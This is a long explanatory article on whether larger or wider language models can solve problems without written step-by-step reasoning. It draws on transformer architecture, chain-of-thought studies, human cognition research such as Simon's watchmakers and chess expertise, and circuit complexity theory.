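# Can Computational Scale Replace Problem Decomposition in Reasoning?

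## What does it mean to solve a problem without dividing it?

Decomposition means dividing a problem into smaller problems and combining their answers. Someone adding 47 and 38 on paper does this by adding the units, carrying the one, and then adding the tens. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also do this when they write out their working before answering a hard question, as they usually do. But they also carry out billions of multiplications for every word they produce, most of them in parallel, which no person can do. Perhaps small models need the written working and a large enough model could do without it. Whether that is true depends on what kind of computation a larger network adds, and therefore on how these networks run.

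### The forward pass

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The network turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. An attention step brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward step then reworks the list at each position separately. The network uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. A forward pass is the whole process from the input through every layer to a single new token.

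Width is how much a network computes side by side in a layer, and depth is how many layers follow one another. Most of the work within a layer can run in parallel given enough processors, but the layers themselves run in series, so layer 30 cannot start until layer 29 has finished.

When companies build bigger models, they mostly add width. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 61 layers, and a list of 7,168 numbers at each position. Its predecessor had 671 billion parameters but the same number of layers and the same length of list, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The growth went into "experts", blocks that sit side by side in a layer, only a few of which are used for any one token. The number of experts per layer rose from 256 to 384, and each expert became 50% larger. Meta's Llama 3 models did get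 deeper with size, but not in proportion. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast language models can generate text, lists 80 layers for the version with 70 billion parameters and 126 for the one with 405 billion, which is about 1.6 times the depth for nearly six times the parameters.

A longer input also adds width rather than depth, because it gives the network more positions to work on at the same time. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that each position reads only from the layer below, so in one pass information can travel at most one step per layer.

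### Why written tokens are the only way back down

To write more than one token, the software appends each new token to the input and runs the network again on the longer text. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this as S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>), where S<sub>k</sub> is the text so far, M is the network and ⊕ means appending. It compares the process to being in a room with a problem on a whiteboard and losing, every ten seconds, all memory of what you have done since you came in. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You could still solve a long problem, but only by leaving partial results on the board.

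Models keep a store of intermediate numbers, called the key-value cache, in addition to the text. Levy and colleagues argue that the cache only saves work, because the network would compute the same numbers again from the same tokens.

A transformer's computation can be pictured as a grid, with the text running from left to right and the layers stacked from bottom to top. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, note that inside a standard transformer information can move only up or to the right. A result that first appears in layer 50 can reach layer 51 and above, at the same position or a later one, but it cannot reach layer 3 at any position. Information can return to the lower layers only through the output. The top layer's result becomes a token, which joins the text and enters at the bottom on the next pass.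 *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) likens this loop to a recurrent network, an older design that fed its internal state back into itself at every step.

The route carries at most about 17 bits per token, because each token is one of 128,000, whereas the list the token came from held thousands of numbers. But the model can use the route every time it writes a token, so with 61 layers and a thousand written tokens, it can perform a chain of dependent operations up to 61,000 layers long.

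A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and then reads back; a direct answer has no such text before it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces chain-of-thought prompting to Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 put a few worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which Roger has five tennis balls and gets two cans of three. A direct-answer prompt includes only the total, while a chain-of-thought prompt first includes the steps that two cans make six balls and that five plus six is eleven. Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" also helped, though often less than worked examples did. Companies have since trained models to write such chains without being prompted to.

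*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) quotes one of the first arguments for giving models a written scratchpad, which was that a model working in a single pass "cannot adapt the amount of compute" to the problem. It uses the same number of layers for a hard sum as for an easy one.

All of this holds for the standard transformer, but not for neural networks in general. Latent reasoning is carried from step to step in a network's internal numbers rather than in text, and in a standard transformer it has to fit within the layers of one pass. Some researchers have proposed feeding the top layer's list of numbers directly back into the bottom layer, with no token in between. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as a way to return results to the lower layers without writing them out.

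### Where the dividing can happen

A model most obviously divides a problem in the text it writes, but it can also do so inside its layers, where some layers compute a partial result and higher ones use it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for this with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete that sentence by reasoning, a model has to identify Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt does not name and whom they call the bridge entity, and then retrieve his mother. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news report on research by Anthropic, describes signs of such steps in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

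A problem can also be divided across several model runs. One run writes a plan, others each take a part, and another combines the results. Each run starts from its own text, so information passes between runs only if one of them writes it down. The serial depth this adds depends on how long the runs are. He and colleagues prove that any fixed number of forward passes, with simple processing in between, is still a shallow computation, one whose depth does not grow with the size of the problem. Five runs that each give a one-token answer therefore add little serial depth, while five that each write ten pages add a lot, but that depth comes from the length of the text rather than from dividing the problem.

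"Solving a problem without dividing it" is ambiguous, because a model that answers without writing out steps may still divide the problem within its layers. People who say that scale might make steps unnecessary usually mean written steps, and the claims below use "steps" in that sense.

### One question, three ways

Greenblatt gives an example in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*: "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Each fact lookup is a hop, so this question has two hops, with 86 as the bridge between them.

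A model might have memorised the question together with its answer. The question is now in a public post, and a model trained on that post could go directly from the wording to "radon" without 86 appearing at any stage. This is the purest case of solving a problem without dividing it, but it is of little use because it fails as soon as someone replaces Tesla with a less famous person. In an intermediate case, Greenblatt notes that "17th US president" so often introduces Andrew Johnson that a network can treat the phrase as another name for him, which turns an apparent two-hop question into something like one hop. A model can also guess correctly without reasoning, so Greenblatt chose question types on which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

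Suppose instead that the model chains the facts inside the network. Lower layers combine "Tesla" with "died" to produce some internal representation of 86, and higher layers use it to retrieve radon. If the network stores the fact about element 86 only in layer 20, but 86 does not emerge until layer 40, the second lookup cannot happen in that pass because nothing can carry the 86 back down. This is true even though the network holds both facts and can retrieve either one alone. Each further hop uses up more of the layers.

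Alternatively, the model can write out the steps, first that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Once the model has written "86", the number enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so every layer is available for the second lookup. It no longer matters which layer stores which fact. But the answer now also depends on the written text, so a model that wrote 87 by mistake would probably go on to say francium.

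Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested that kind of dependence on a task where models tracked four lettered boxes through a list of swaps, writing the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue. In Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters, the rest of the chain and the answer followed the false step 97% to 100% of the time. At 0.6 billion parameters, they did so only 16% to 18% of the time, largely because models that small could not keep track of the boxes. On this task, at least, the capable models were using what they had written.

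Memorising and internal chaining both produce the single word "radon", so telling them apart requires either asking carefully built questions or examining the network's internals.

### What "more scale" can mean

"Scale" can mean at least three things. One is a larger trained model, which, as the DeepSeek and Llama figures show, is mostly wider and sometimes also deeper. Another is more parallel attempts, where the same model answers the same question many times and a vote or a checking program selects among the results. No attempt uses another's output, so apart from the final selection, the longest chain of dependent steps in a hundred attempts is no longer than the longest chain in a single attempt. The third is more sequential steps, meaning a longer chain of thought.

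Extra attempts and longer chains both use test-time compute, the computing done when a model answers rather than when it is trained. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and three settings: one answers quickly without a separate stretch of reasoning, one reasons at length, and one reasons at even greater length. For the longest setting, DeepSeek adds a prompt instruction to "comprehensively decompose the problem" and write out every intermediate step. Asking for more division to get the model's best performance suggests that division still helps at this scale, though it may show only what worked for this model and its training. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports that longer reasoning can also lower accuracy.

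The idea that scale can replace decomposition therefore means that a larger model, or more attempts, can substitute for more sequential steps.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that if a model can solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps, some larger model could solve it in one pass, using enough parallel computation to make the steps unnecessary.

The weak form of the claim is that each increase in scale lets a model do in one pass some of the work that used to need written steps. It leaves open how far this can continue.

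A precursor of both was narrower than the strong form. *The Future of AI* (2024), a blogger's notes on a talk by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, describes his 2014 hypothesis that a large network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. Part of the reasoning was that real neurons are slow. Only a few can fire one after another in that time, so whatever the brain does that quickly cannot need many serial steps. The strong claim extends the idea to problems that take people hours.

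It isn't clear how many researchers would defend the strong form, but they often come close to assuming it. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, observe that research on scaling usually reports a model's parameters and its total computation as single numbers, as if width and depth were interchangeable. They argue instead that for many important problems, more parallel computation is not enough and progress needs more serial computation. They use Sudoku as an example. Extra processors help with an easy puzzle because many blanks can be filled independently. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so the work has to be done in order, even though the total may equal that of many easy puzzles.

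Read literally, the strong claim is trivially true, because a big enough table could list the right answer to every possible input, and looking up an entry takes hardly any serial steps. But a table covering every possible question of 18 tokens would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The claim is worth arguing about only if "enough" computing means an amount available to a model that someone could build and train.

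On that reading, direct answers would have to stay accurate as problems get longer. Evidence for the strong claim would be a series of models whose accuracy without written steps approaches their accuracy with them on problems with many dependent steps. Evidence against it would be a task that models solve easily with written steps but fail at every size when they must answer directly. Stronger evidence would be a proof that no network of practical width can do the task in a fixed number of layers. Even a proof would not rule the claim out in practice. Liu and colleagues concede that a problem can be serial in general while most cases that come up have a parallel shortcut, and that an approximate parallel answer may be good enough.

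The weak claim is true if larger or newer models can correctly answer, without written steps, problems that earlier models had to work through in writing, provided that memorising and guessing do not explain the change. It would be false if accuracy without written steps stayed flat as models grew.

Xin's boxes show how the weak claim could hold while the strong one fails. Without written steps, the share of two-swap problems that the Qwen3 chat models solved rose from 9% at the smallest size to 58% at the largest, as the weak claim predicts. With four or more swaps, every capable model was at chance without written steps, but the largest was almost always right even at 24 swaps when it wrote its steps. These results give the strong claim little support, but they don't refute it, because the largest model has only 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Dozens of layers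 should also be enough in principle to track four swaps, so the models probably failed more because of what they had learned to do in one pass than because of any limit on what one pass can do.

A public prediction against the weak claim has also failed. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao guessed that by 2026 language models without a chain of thought would still be unable to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Greenblatt found two models that got it right on all 128 tries. This test is easier than the Tesla question, though, because the two facts do not depend on each other. A network can look both up at the same time and then add them, which mostly requires width.

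How far the weak claim extends is less certain. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate that the length of tasks models can complete by answering directly, measured by how long the tasks take people, has doubled about once a year since 2019. An earlier estimate of the doubling time for software tasks with written reasoning was about six months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, models can do more and more in a single pass, but the gap between that and what they can do with written reasoning is growing.

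## Why do people divide problems, and do the same reasons apply to large models?

People might divide problems because they can hold very little in mind at once, or because the problems themselves come in parts. If people's limited capacity is the whole explanation, a network with vastly more capacity should have little need to divide anything. But a bigger network still has to deal with those parts if they belong to the problems themselves.

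### How little people can hold in mind

To multiply 47 by 38 in your head, you might calculate 47 × 8 = 376, remember that result while you calculate 47 × 30 = 1,410, and then add the two to get 1,786. Each step is easy, but so is forgetting the 376 before you need it. You have to hold it in what psychologists call working memory.

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and tried to repeat it. They managed about nine binary digits, eight decimal digits or five one-syllable words. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about ten times as much information as a binary digit, so the limit cannot be a fixed amount of information. Miller concluded that the limit is on the number of chunks, or familiar units, however much information each one contains. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, trained himself to hear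 binary digits in groups (1010 as "ten", for example) and could then repeat about 40 digits.

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that seven is too high because people in these experiments group items together and rehearse them silently. When the experiment prevents both, they remember three to five chunks. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are too many to remember one by one, but a reader who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks to remember. Chen and Cowan later found that people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair (reviewed in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*).

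Researchers still disagree about how many items people can hold in short-term memory and about what sets the limit. Some think the limit arises because memories fade with time, not because room runs out, and others think there is no separate short-term store. The difference between three items and nine hardly matters for a comparison with a neural network. Because people can hold so few items at once, they have to keep the pieces of a problem small, but this does not explain which pieces they choose.

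### The cost of planning

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) argue in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* that people divide problems to reduce the effort of planning. One of their examples is a trip from work to the post office. You could look for the quickest route, or you could go by way of the café you visit every morning, which may be a longer walk but takes less thought if the rest of the way is easier to plan from there.

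In their model, planning a route to a subgoal has the value R = −|π| − t, where |π| is the number of places on the route and t is the number of steps taken to search for it. The formula does not include memory. The best subgoals give the highest total value, averaged over all the trips a person might have to make.

Dividing a problem can greatly reduce the search it requires. With ten options at every junction and six moves to make, there are a million possible routes. If you already know a good halfway point, you can instead do two searches of a thousand routes each. But the benefit depends on the search method. Correa and colleagues found that, on a small grid, a subgoal at the midpoint reduced the computation needed by systematic methods but increased it for a random walk, which often reaches the goal without passing through the midpoint.

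They then had 806 people learn to navigate networks of eight locations, 30 networks in all, and asked which location they would use as a subgoal on various trips. Of the theories about how an ideal planner would divide the task, the best predictor of their answers was the one based on how much computation planning takes. A simple rule predicted the answers even better: pick the location that lies on the largest number of shortest routes. The rule and the theory mostly agree, so people may use something like the rule to approximate the full calculation with less computation.

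The experiment is better evidence of where people divide a task than of why they divide it at all, since the instructions told participants that subgoals might help. However, participants tended to take longer routes if they reported using subgoals less often.

### Problems that come in parts

Memory and planning time are both limits of the solver. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, starts instead from the systems people deal with. He describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls separate the rooms inside, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature. You can ignore the other rooms when predicting one room's temperatures over the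 first few hours, and after that one thermometer per room is enough.

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when the connections within each part are much stronger than those between parts. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run only the overall state of the others affects it. He argues that companies, economies and molecules have this structure, and that most things in the world are only weakly connected to most other things. However good their memory is, anyone working on such a system can save effort by dealing with the parts separately and then with the few connections between them.

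Simon also acknowledged that people may fail to understand, or even notice, any important systems that do not divide into parts. The world may therefore look more divisible to us than it is. This may be the best reason to expect something new from very large networks, which could in principle track thousands of interactions that a person working part by part would have to ignore.

### Two watchmakers

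Dividing a task also limits the damage when something goes wrong. Simon illustrates this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts and whose telephones keep ringing. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), and a call ruins only the one he is working on.

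Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added. Hora then finishes a ten-part assembly without interruption with probability 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%, while Tempus finishes a whole 1,000-part watch with probability 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 43 in a million. Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. The exact figure is nearer 2,000, because Simon counted each of Hora's attempts at an assembly as five parts' work, but nine in ten attempts succeed and therefore take ten parts' work.

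If p is the chance of interruption, a watchmaker has to add ((1 − p)<sup>−n</sup> − 1)/p parts on average before completing n in a row. Counting a finished subassembly as one part when Hora joins it to others, this gives:

| Chance of interruption per part | Parts Tempus adds per watch | Parts Hora adds per watch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |
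| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |

Hora's whole advantage is that one interruption destroys less work, which has nothing to do with memory. Even with perfect memory and a much bigger workbench, Tempus would still lose the watch whenever the phone rang. Hora's advantage shrinks as interruptions become rarer. Below about one interruption per 5,000 parts added, the extra joining takes more time than it saves.

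Extra assistants would help both watchmakers, but they would help Hora more because he has divided the watch. If Tempus had 23,000 assistants each building a whole watch, on average one of them would finish without interruption. For a watch of 2,000 parts, he would need more than 500 million. With Hora's design, 100 assistants could build all the small subassemblies at once, ten could join those, and one could finish the watch. Leaving interruptions aside, the longest chain of steps would fall from 1,000 to 30.

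Simon applies the idea to problem solving, where a partial result that is recognisably closer to the goal serves as the stable subassembly. He imagines a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the average falls to about 500. Without the clicks, the safe still has ten separate dials, but working on them one at a time doesn't help because the person can't tell when one is right.

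### Experts who see the answer

Chess provides some of the best human evidence that practice can eliminate steps. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or perhaps fewer, but the moves they consider are better. Masters could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master replaced about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Chase and Simon concluded that the master has an ordinary memory but sees familiar groups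 where a beginner sees single pieces. After years of practice, the master sees what once took slow, deliberate reasoning. If training does something similar for a network, one would expect the weak claim about scale to hold.

Three players is a tiny sample, and the result on random boards has not held up completely. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled random positions better than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own. The advantage was only about one extra piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five on real positions. A player who knows many patterns will find a few by chance even on a random board.

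Chess masters still divide the board, however, into fewer and larger parts. Remembering whole games seems to have contributed little to their recall. In a test on nine new positions, Chase and Simon's master recognised four, but recalled 83% of the pieces in those four and 79% in the other five. Masters also still search ahead, even if they start from better moves. The skill depends heavily on the position resembling ones they have studied, as the random boards show.

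### Which reasons apply to a network

The limit on working memory is the reason that applies least to large models. A large model has thousands of numbers to work with at every position in the text, and nothing in that design limits it to four chunks. But lack of room is not the only obstacle. Xin's four boxes would fit in most people's working memory, yet the models lost track of them within a few swaps unless they wrote out their steps.

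A model can do much of the computation for planning during training. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained small transformers to produce shortest routes through the 30 networks that Correa and colleagues had used and some larger ones. On trips held back from training, models with only two layers got the entire route right about 80% of the time. When several routes were equally short, the models tended to produce those through the locations that people pick as subgoals, even though training had sampled the equally short routes equally often. Models trained on random walks did not show this tendency, so it seems to come from learning to produce efficient routes.

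The models' skill, like the chess master's, relies on familiar material. The models that reached 80% could handle only networks they had trained on. A version that received the connections as part of its input solved just over 60% of the longer trips in new networks. A model that favors useful halfway points does not necessarily divide the trip there. When Li and McClelland let another version fill in the route in any order, it did not begin with the locations people choose. All of these models produced their routes one location at a time, so they are not examples of answering in a single pass.

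Errors remain a reason to divide problems. A larger model may make fewer mistakes per step, which moves it towards the rows of the watchmakers' table where dividing gains little. But longer tasks leave more room for error. If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 90% of the time and one of 50,000 steps less than 1% of the time. Writing down partial results keeps them from being lost but does not make them correct. Hora always knows when the phone has rung, whereas a model may get no signal that a step is wrong and may build on it, as Xin's larger models did. Dividing a problem can contain errors only if something shows whether a step is right, as the click does for the safe.

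A larger or more reliable solver does not remove the dependence between steps. Hora's assistants cannot join the small subassemblies until those are built, so even with unlimited help and no interruptions, the watch takes 30 sequential steps. A network has to carry out such a chain within its layers or write intermediate results as text. Nearly decomposable problems are easier in this respect because a wide layer can work on their weakly connected parts in parallel. Some problems that seem to need a long chain of steps also have shortcuts, just as Hora's design reduces 1,000 sequential steps to 30. Complexity theory offers ways to tell which problems are likely to have them.

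## Can a wider network do without sequential steps?

A machine with enough hardware could add two long numbers without working out the carries in order. People adding by hand work from right to left because each column may need a carry from the column to its right. But a column receives a carry exactly when some column further right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. In 2,547 + 1,458, the units add up to 15 and the tens and hundreds to 9 each, so the thousands receive a carry. This test doesn't require knowing the other carries, so the machine could check every pair of columns at once. For two 1,000-digit numbers, about 500,000 checks running side by side would replace 1,000 sequential steps.

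Here, a little extra width can replace sequential steps. Other problems need more width for each step replaced, and for some, extra width probably helps very little.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists use circuits to study whether width can replace sequential steps. A circuit is a network of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. Its size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Fixed depth means the depth doesn't change with the input length n, and polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A majority gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if more than half of them are 1. Adding, multiplying and sorting numbers are in TC0.

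Everything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do in one pass is also in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) give the standard argument in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Each layer does arithmetic on lists of numbers, and a small circuit of fixed depth can carry out each operation. The hardest operation is attention, which needs majority gates to average numbers from up to n positions. The depth of the combined circuit depends on the number of layers but not on the length of the input, so the circuit for an 80-layer model is no deeper for a question of 100,000 tokens than for one of ten. Widening the layers adds gates without adding depth, so the model stays in TC0 as long as its width grows only polynomially with n.

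The argument assumes that the network stores each number with about log n bits, enough to count the positions in the input. A transformer with unlimited precision could do more, but no real computer offers that. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that using a fixed number of bits restricts transformers to problems in AC0, the class for circuits without majority gates. Those circuits provably cannot tell whether most of their inputs are 1.

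A second assumption, called uniformity, is that one simple procedure can build the network for every input length. Without it, you could store a different answer in each network, including answers no computer program could compute, and count the problem as solved.

### What it costs to remove depth

A lookup table that lists the answer to every possible input is the extreme case of trading depth for width. As a circuit, it has one AND gate for each input whose answer is yes, all connected to a single OR gate. The circuit has only two or three levels for any problem, but each extra bit of input can double the number of AND gates. Ten bits need up to 1,024, and 20 bits need up to about a million.

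Liu and colleagues point out that the universal approximation theorem has the same weakness. It guarantees that a three-layer network can approximate any continuous function, but it sets no limit on the network's width. With polynomial width, a network of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0. An exponentially wide network would be impossible to train, because it would need exponentially many examples to set its weights.

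### Tracking the cups

Some problems fall between long addition and the lookup table, and width helps with these only if the network also has some depth. An example is the street game in which someone hides a ball under one of three cups and then swaps the cups around. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow it, which takes n steps for n swaps, and each step must wait for the previous one to finish.

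A faster method ignores the ball at first. Suppose the swaps are left with middle, middle with right, left with right, and left with middle again. One helper takes the first two swaps and works out where they send each cup. At the same time, a second helper does this for the last two. Combining their results gives the effect of all four:

| Swaps | The left cup goes to | The middle cup goes to | The right cup goes to |
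|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | right | left | middle |
| Third and fourth | right | left | middle |
| All four | middle | right | left |

If the ball starts on the left, it ends up in the middle. With 1,024 swaps, 512 helpers combine them into pairs, 256 combine the pairs into fours, and so on, and the answer is ready after ten rounds. In general, n swaps take about log<sub>2</sub> n rounds. The total work is about three times that of following the ball, since each helper has to track all three cups. The method saves time because a record of 500 swaps is no bigger than a record of one, since both only list where three cups go.

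This parallel method is also a decomposition. It divides the sequence into halves and the halves into smaller halves, then combines the answers, much as Hora builds a watch from subassemblies. Following the ball decomposes the problem too, into single swaps. The extra width makes a better decomposition possible, but the ten rounds still have to happen in order. A network that used this method would still be decomposing the problem, even though it would write no steps.

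A still wider network could track three or four cups through any number of swaps in a fixed number of rounds, because the ways of rearranging so few objects have a special structure that TC0 circuits can exploit. It probably couldn't do this for five or more cups. A theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in depth proportional to log n when each gate takes at most two inputs. A fixed-depth method for five cups therefore exists only if TC0 and NC1 are the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

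Xin's models had to track only four boxes, so complexity theory gives no reason to expect a fixed-depth network to fail at that task, no matter how many swaps there are.

### Depth against width and written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how much depth a transformer needs for two kinds of problem. The first is recognising a regular language, which means checking a string of symbols by reading them one at a time while remembering only which of a fixed number of states the process is in. Tracking cups is an example, with the swaps as symbols and the arrangements of the cups as states. The second is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a route leads from one point to another, given all the direct links between points. Chains of logical inference have this form.

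For both problems, depth proportional to log n is enough. Strings of n symbols need at most 4⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ + 5 layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and the construction uses the same kind of repeated combining as the cups. For graphs of n points, 2⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ + 18 layers are enough. The network first marks every pair of points joined by a direct link. In the next round, it marks every pair i and j for which some point k has marked routes from i to k and from k to j, which covers routes of two links. Further rounds cover four links, eight links and so on, and each doubling takes two layers.

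If the usual conjectures hold, other ways of adding computation do much worse. A fixed-depth network would need its width to grow faster than any polynomial in n. If it used a chain of thought, the number of written steps would have to grow faster than log n.

Although each written token lets a model start again from its first layer, the result about written steps holds because a wide enough circuit of fixed depth can examine every possible short chain at once. It checks whether the model would really have written each token and keeps the one chain that passes. This is possible because, with a vocabulary of fixed size, the number of chains of log n tokens is polynomial in n. For an input of 1,000 tokens, though, log<sub>2</sub> n is about 10, and ten tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can form more than 10<sup>50</sup> chains. The theorem is about what happens as inputs grow, so ten written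 tokens can still be very useful to a real model.

The formulas for depth can also be solved for the longest input that a given number of layers can handle. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for strings of 107 symbols and graphs of 128 points, and 80 layers for strings of 440,000 symbols and graphs of 2.1 billion points. The string figures leave out the rounding, which would lower them to 64 and about 262,000. Either way, 2.5 times as many layers can handle strings about 4,000 times as long.

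The figures for graphs assume a very wide network, because the construction needs n³ extra positions in the input, one for every combination of i, j and k. A graph of 128 points needs about 2.1 million of them, and one of 2.1 billion points would need about 10<sup>28</sup>. An input of a million tokens has room for only 99 points, so width would limit an 80-layer model using this construction long before depth did.

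The theorems show what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, but training might never find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers to track rearrangements of five objects and recorded the longest sequence each model could handle with at least 95% accuracy. With a width of 512, handling sequences twice as long took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. With six layers, doubling the width lengthened the longest sequence by only about seven symbols.

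According to the lines fitted to these results, a model with a width of 512 can handle about 23 symbols with six layers and about 313 with 24. To handle 313 with only six layers, it would need a width of nearly 700 trillion. The widest model trained had a width of 1,024, so that number shouldn't be taken literally, but it gives an idea of how poorly width substitutes for depth.

### Filler tokens and long chains of thought

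Filler tokens, which are tokens without content placed before the answer, also give a model more parallel computation. Like any longer input, they add width but no depth, and they have had mixed results in practice. Researchers already knew that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many filler tokens can solve only problems in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that it can solve all of them.

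The proof uses the fact that every problem in TC0 corresponds to a logical formula about positions in the input. The formula can contain phrases such as "there is a position i such that" or "for most pairs of positions i and j". If the formula has k variables and the input has n positions, n<sup>k</sup> filler tokens provide one for every way of assigning positions to the variables. Each layer works out one more level of the formula for all the assignments at once. For example, a formula that checks whether any symbol occurs twice in a list of 100 needs two variables, so 10,000 filler tokens can each compare one pair of positions.

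Svete and colleagues extended this result to the type of attention that real models use. They also found that once a transformer has filler tokens, lengthening the list of numbers at each position does not let it solve any new problems, but adding layers does. If the depth can grow as some fixed power of log n, transformers with filler tokens can solve the problems in NC, the class that complexity theorists treat as efficiently solvable in parallel.

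Long chains of thought let a transformer solve still more problems. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with polynomially many written tokens, a fixed-depth transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. The proof has a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records one step of the machine. The transformer adds up the machine's earlier moves to get its current place on the tape, then finds the machine's last visit there and copies the symbol it wrote. This takes only a fixed number of layers, so the network can carry out a computation of any length as long as it writes down every step.

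### Problems that may have no shortcut

Tracking the cups with a chain of thought that writes one token per step would be slower than necessary, because combining the swaps in pairs takes far fewer rounds. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis is about problems where nothing like pairing works. It holds that many important problems need more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. Liu and colleagues, who proposed it, call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC. By this strict definition, tracking five cups is a parallel problem, even though no fixed-depth network can do it if TC0 and NC1 differ.

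Their simplest example is Rule 110, which governs a row of black and white cells. A cell is black in the next row if it or its right-hand neighbour is black now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are black. To find the colour of one cell 1,000 rows down, you could compute every row in between or try to combine steps, as with the swaps.

A table for one step needs eight entries, because the new colour depends on three cells. After two steps the colour depends on five cells, which takes 32 entries, and after t steps it takes 2<sup>2t+1</sup>. A table that covers ten steps at a time has about two million entries and reduces the 1,000 steps to 100. Covering 20 steps at a time would reduce them to 50, but the table would have more than two trillion entries. The table quadruples in size with each added step, unlike the record of the swaps, which stayed the same size however many swaps it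 covered. Some extra width is therefore worthwhile, but the table soon becomes too large to be practical.

The failure of one shortcut doesn't rule out a better one, but P-completeness is evidence against it. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. The standard example is the circuit value problem, in which you compute the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates from its inputs. Predicting Rule 110 is also P-complete, because with the right starting row its cells can imitate any computer. If anyone found a fast parallel method for either problem, every problem in P would have one, including many that researchers have tried for decades to parallelise. If P and NC differ, the depth has to grow faster than any fixed power of log n, though that doesn't prove that 1,000 rows need 1,000 steps.

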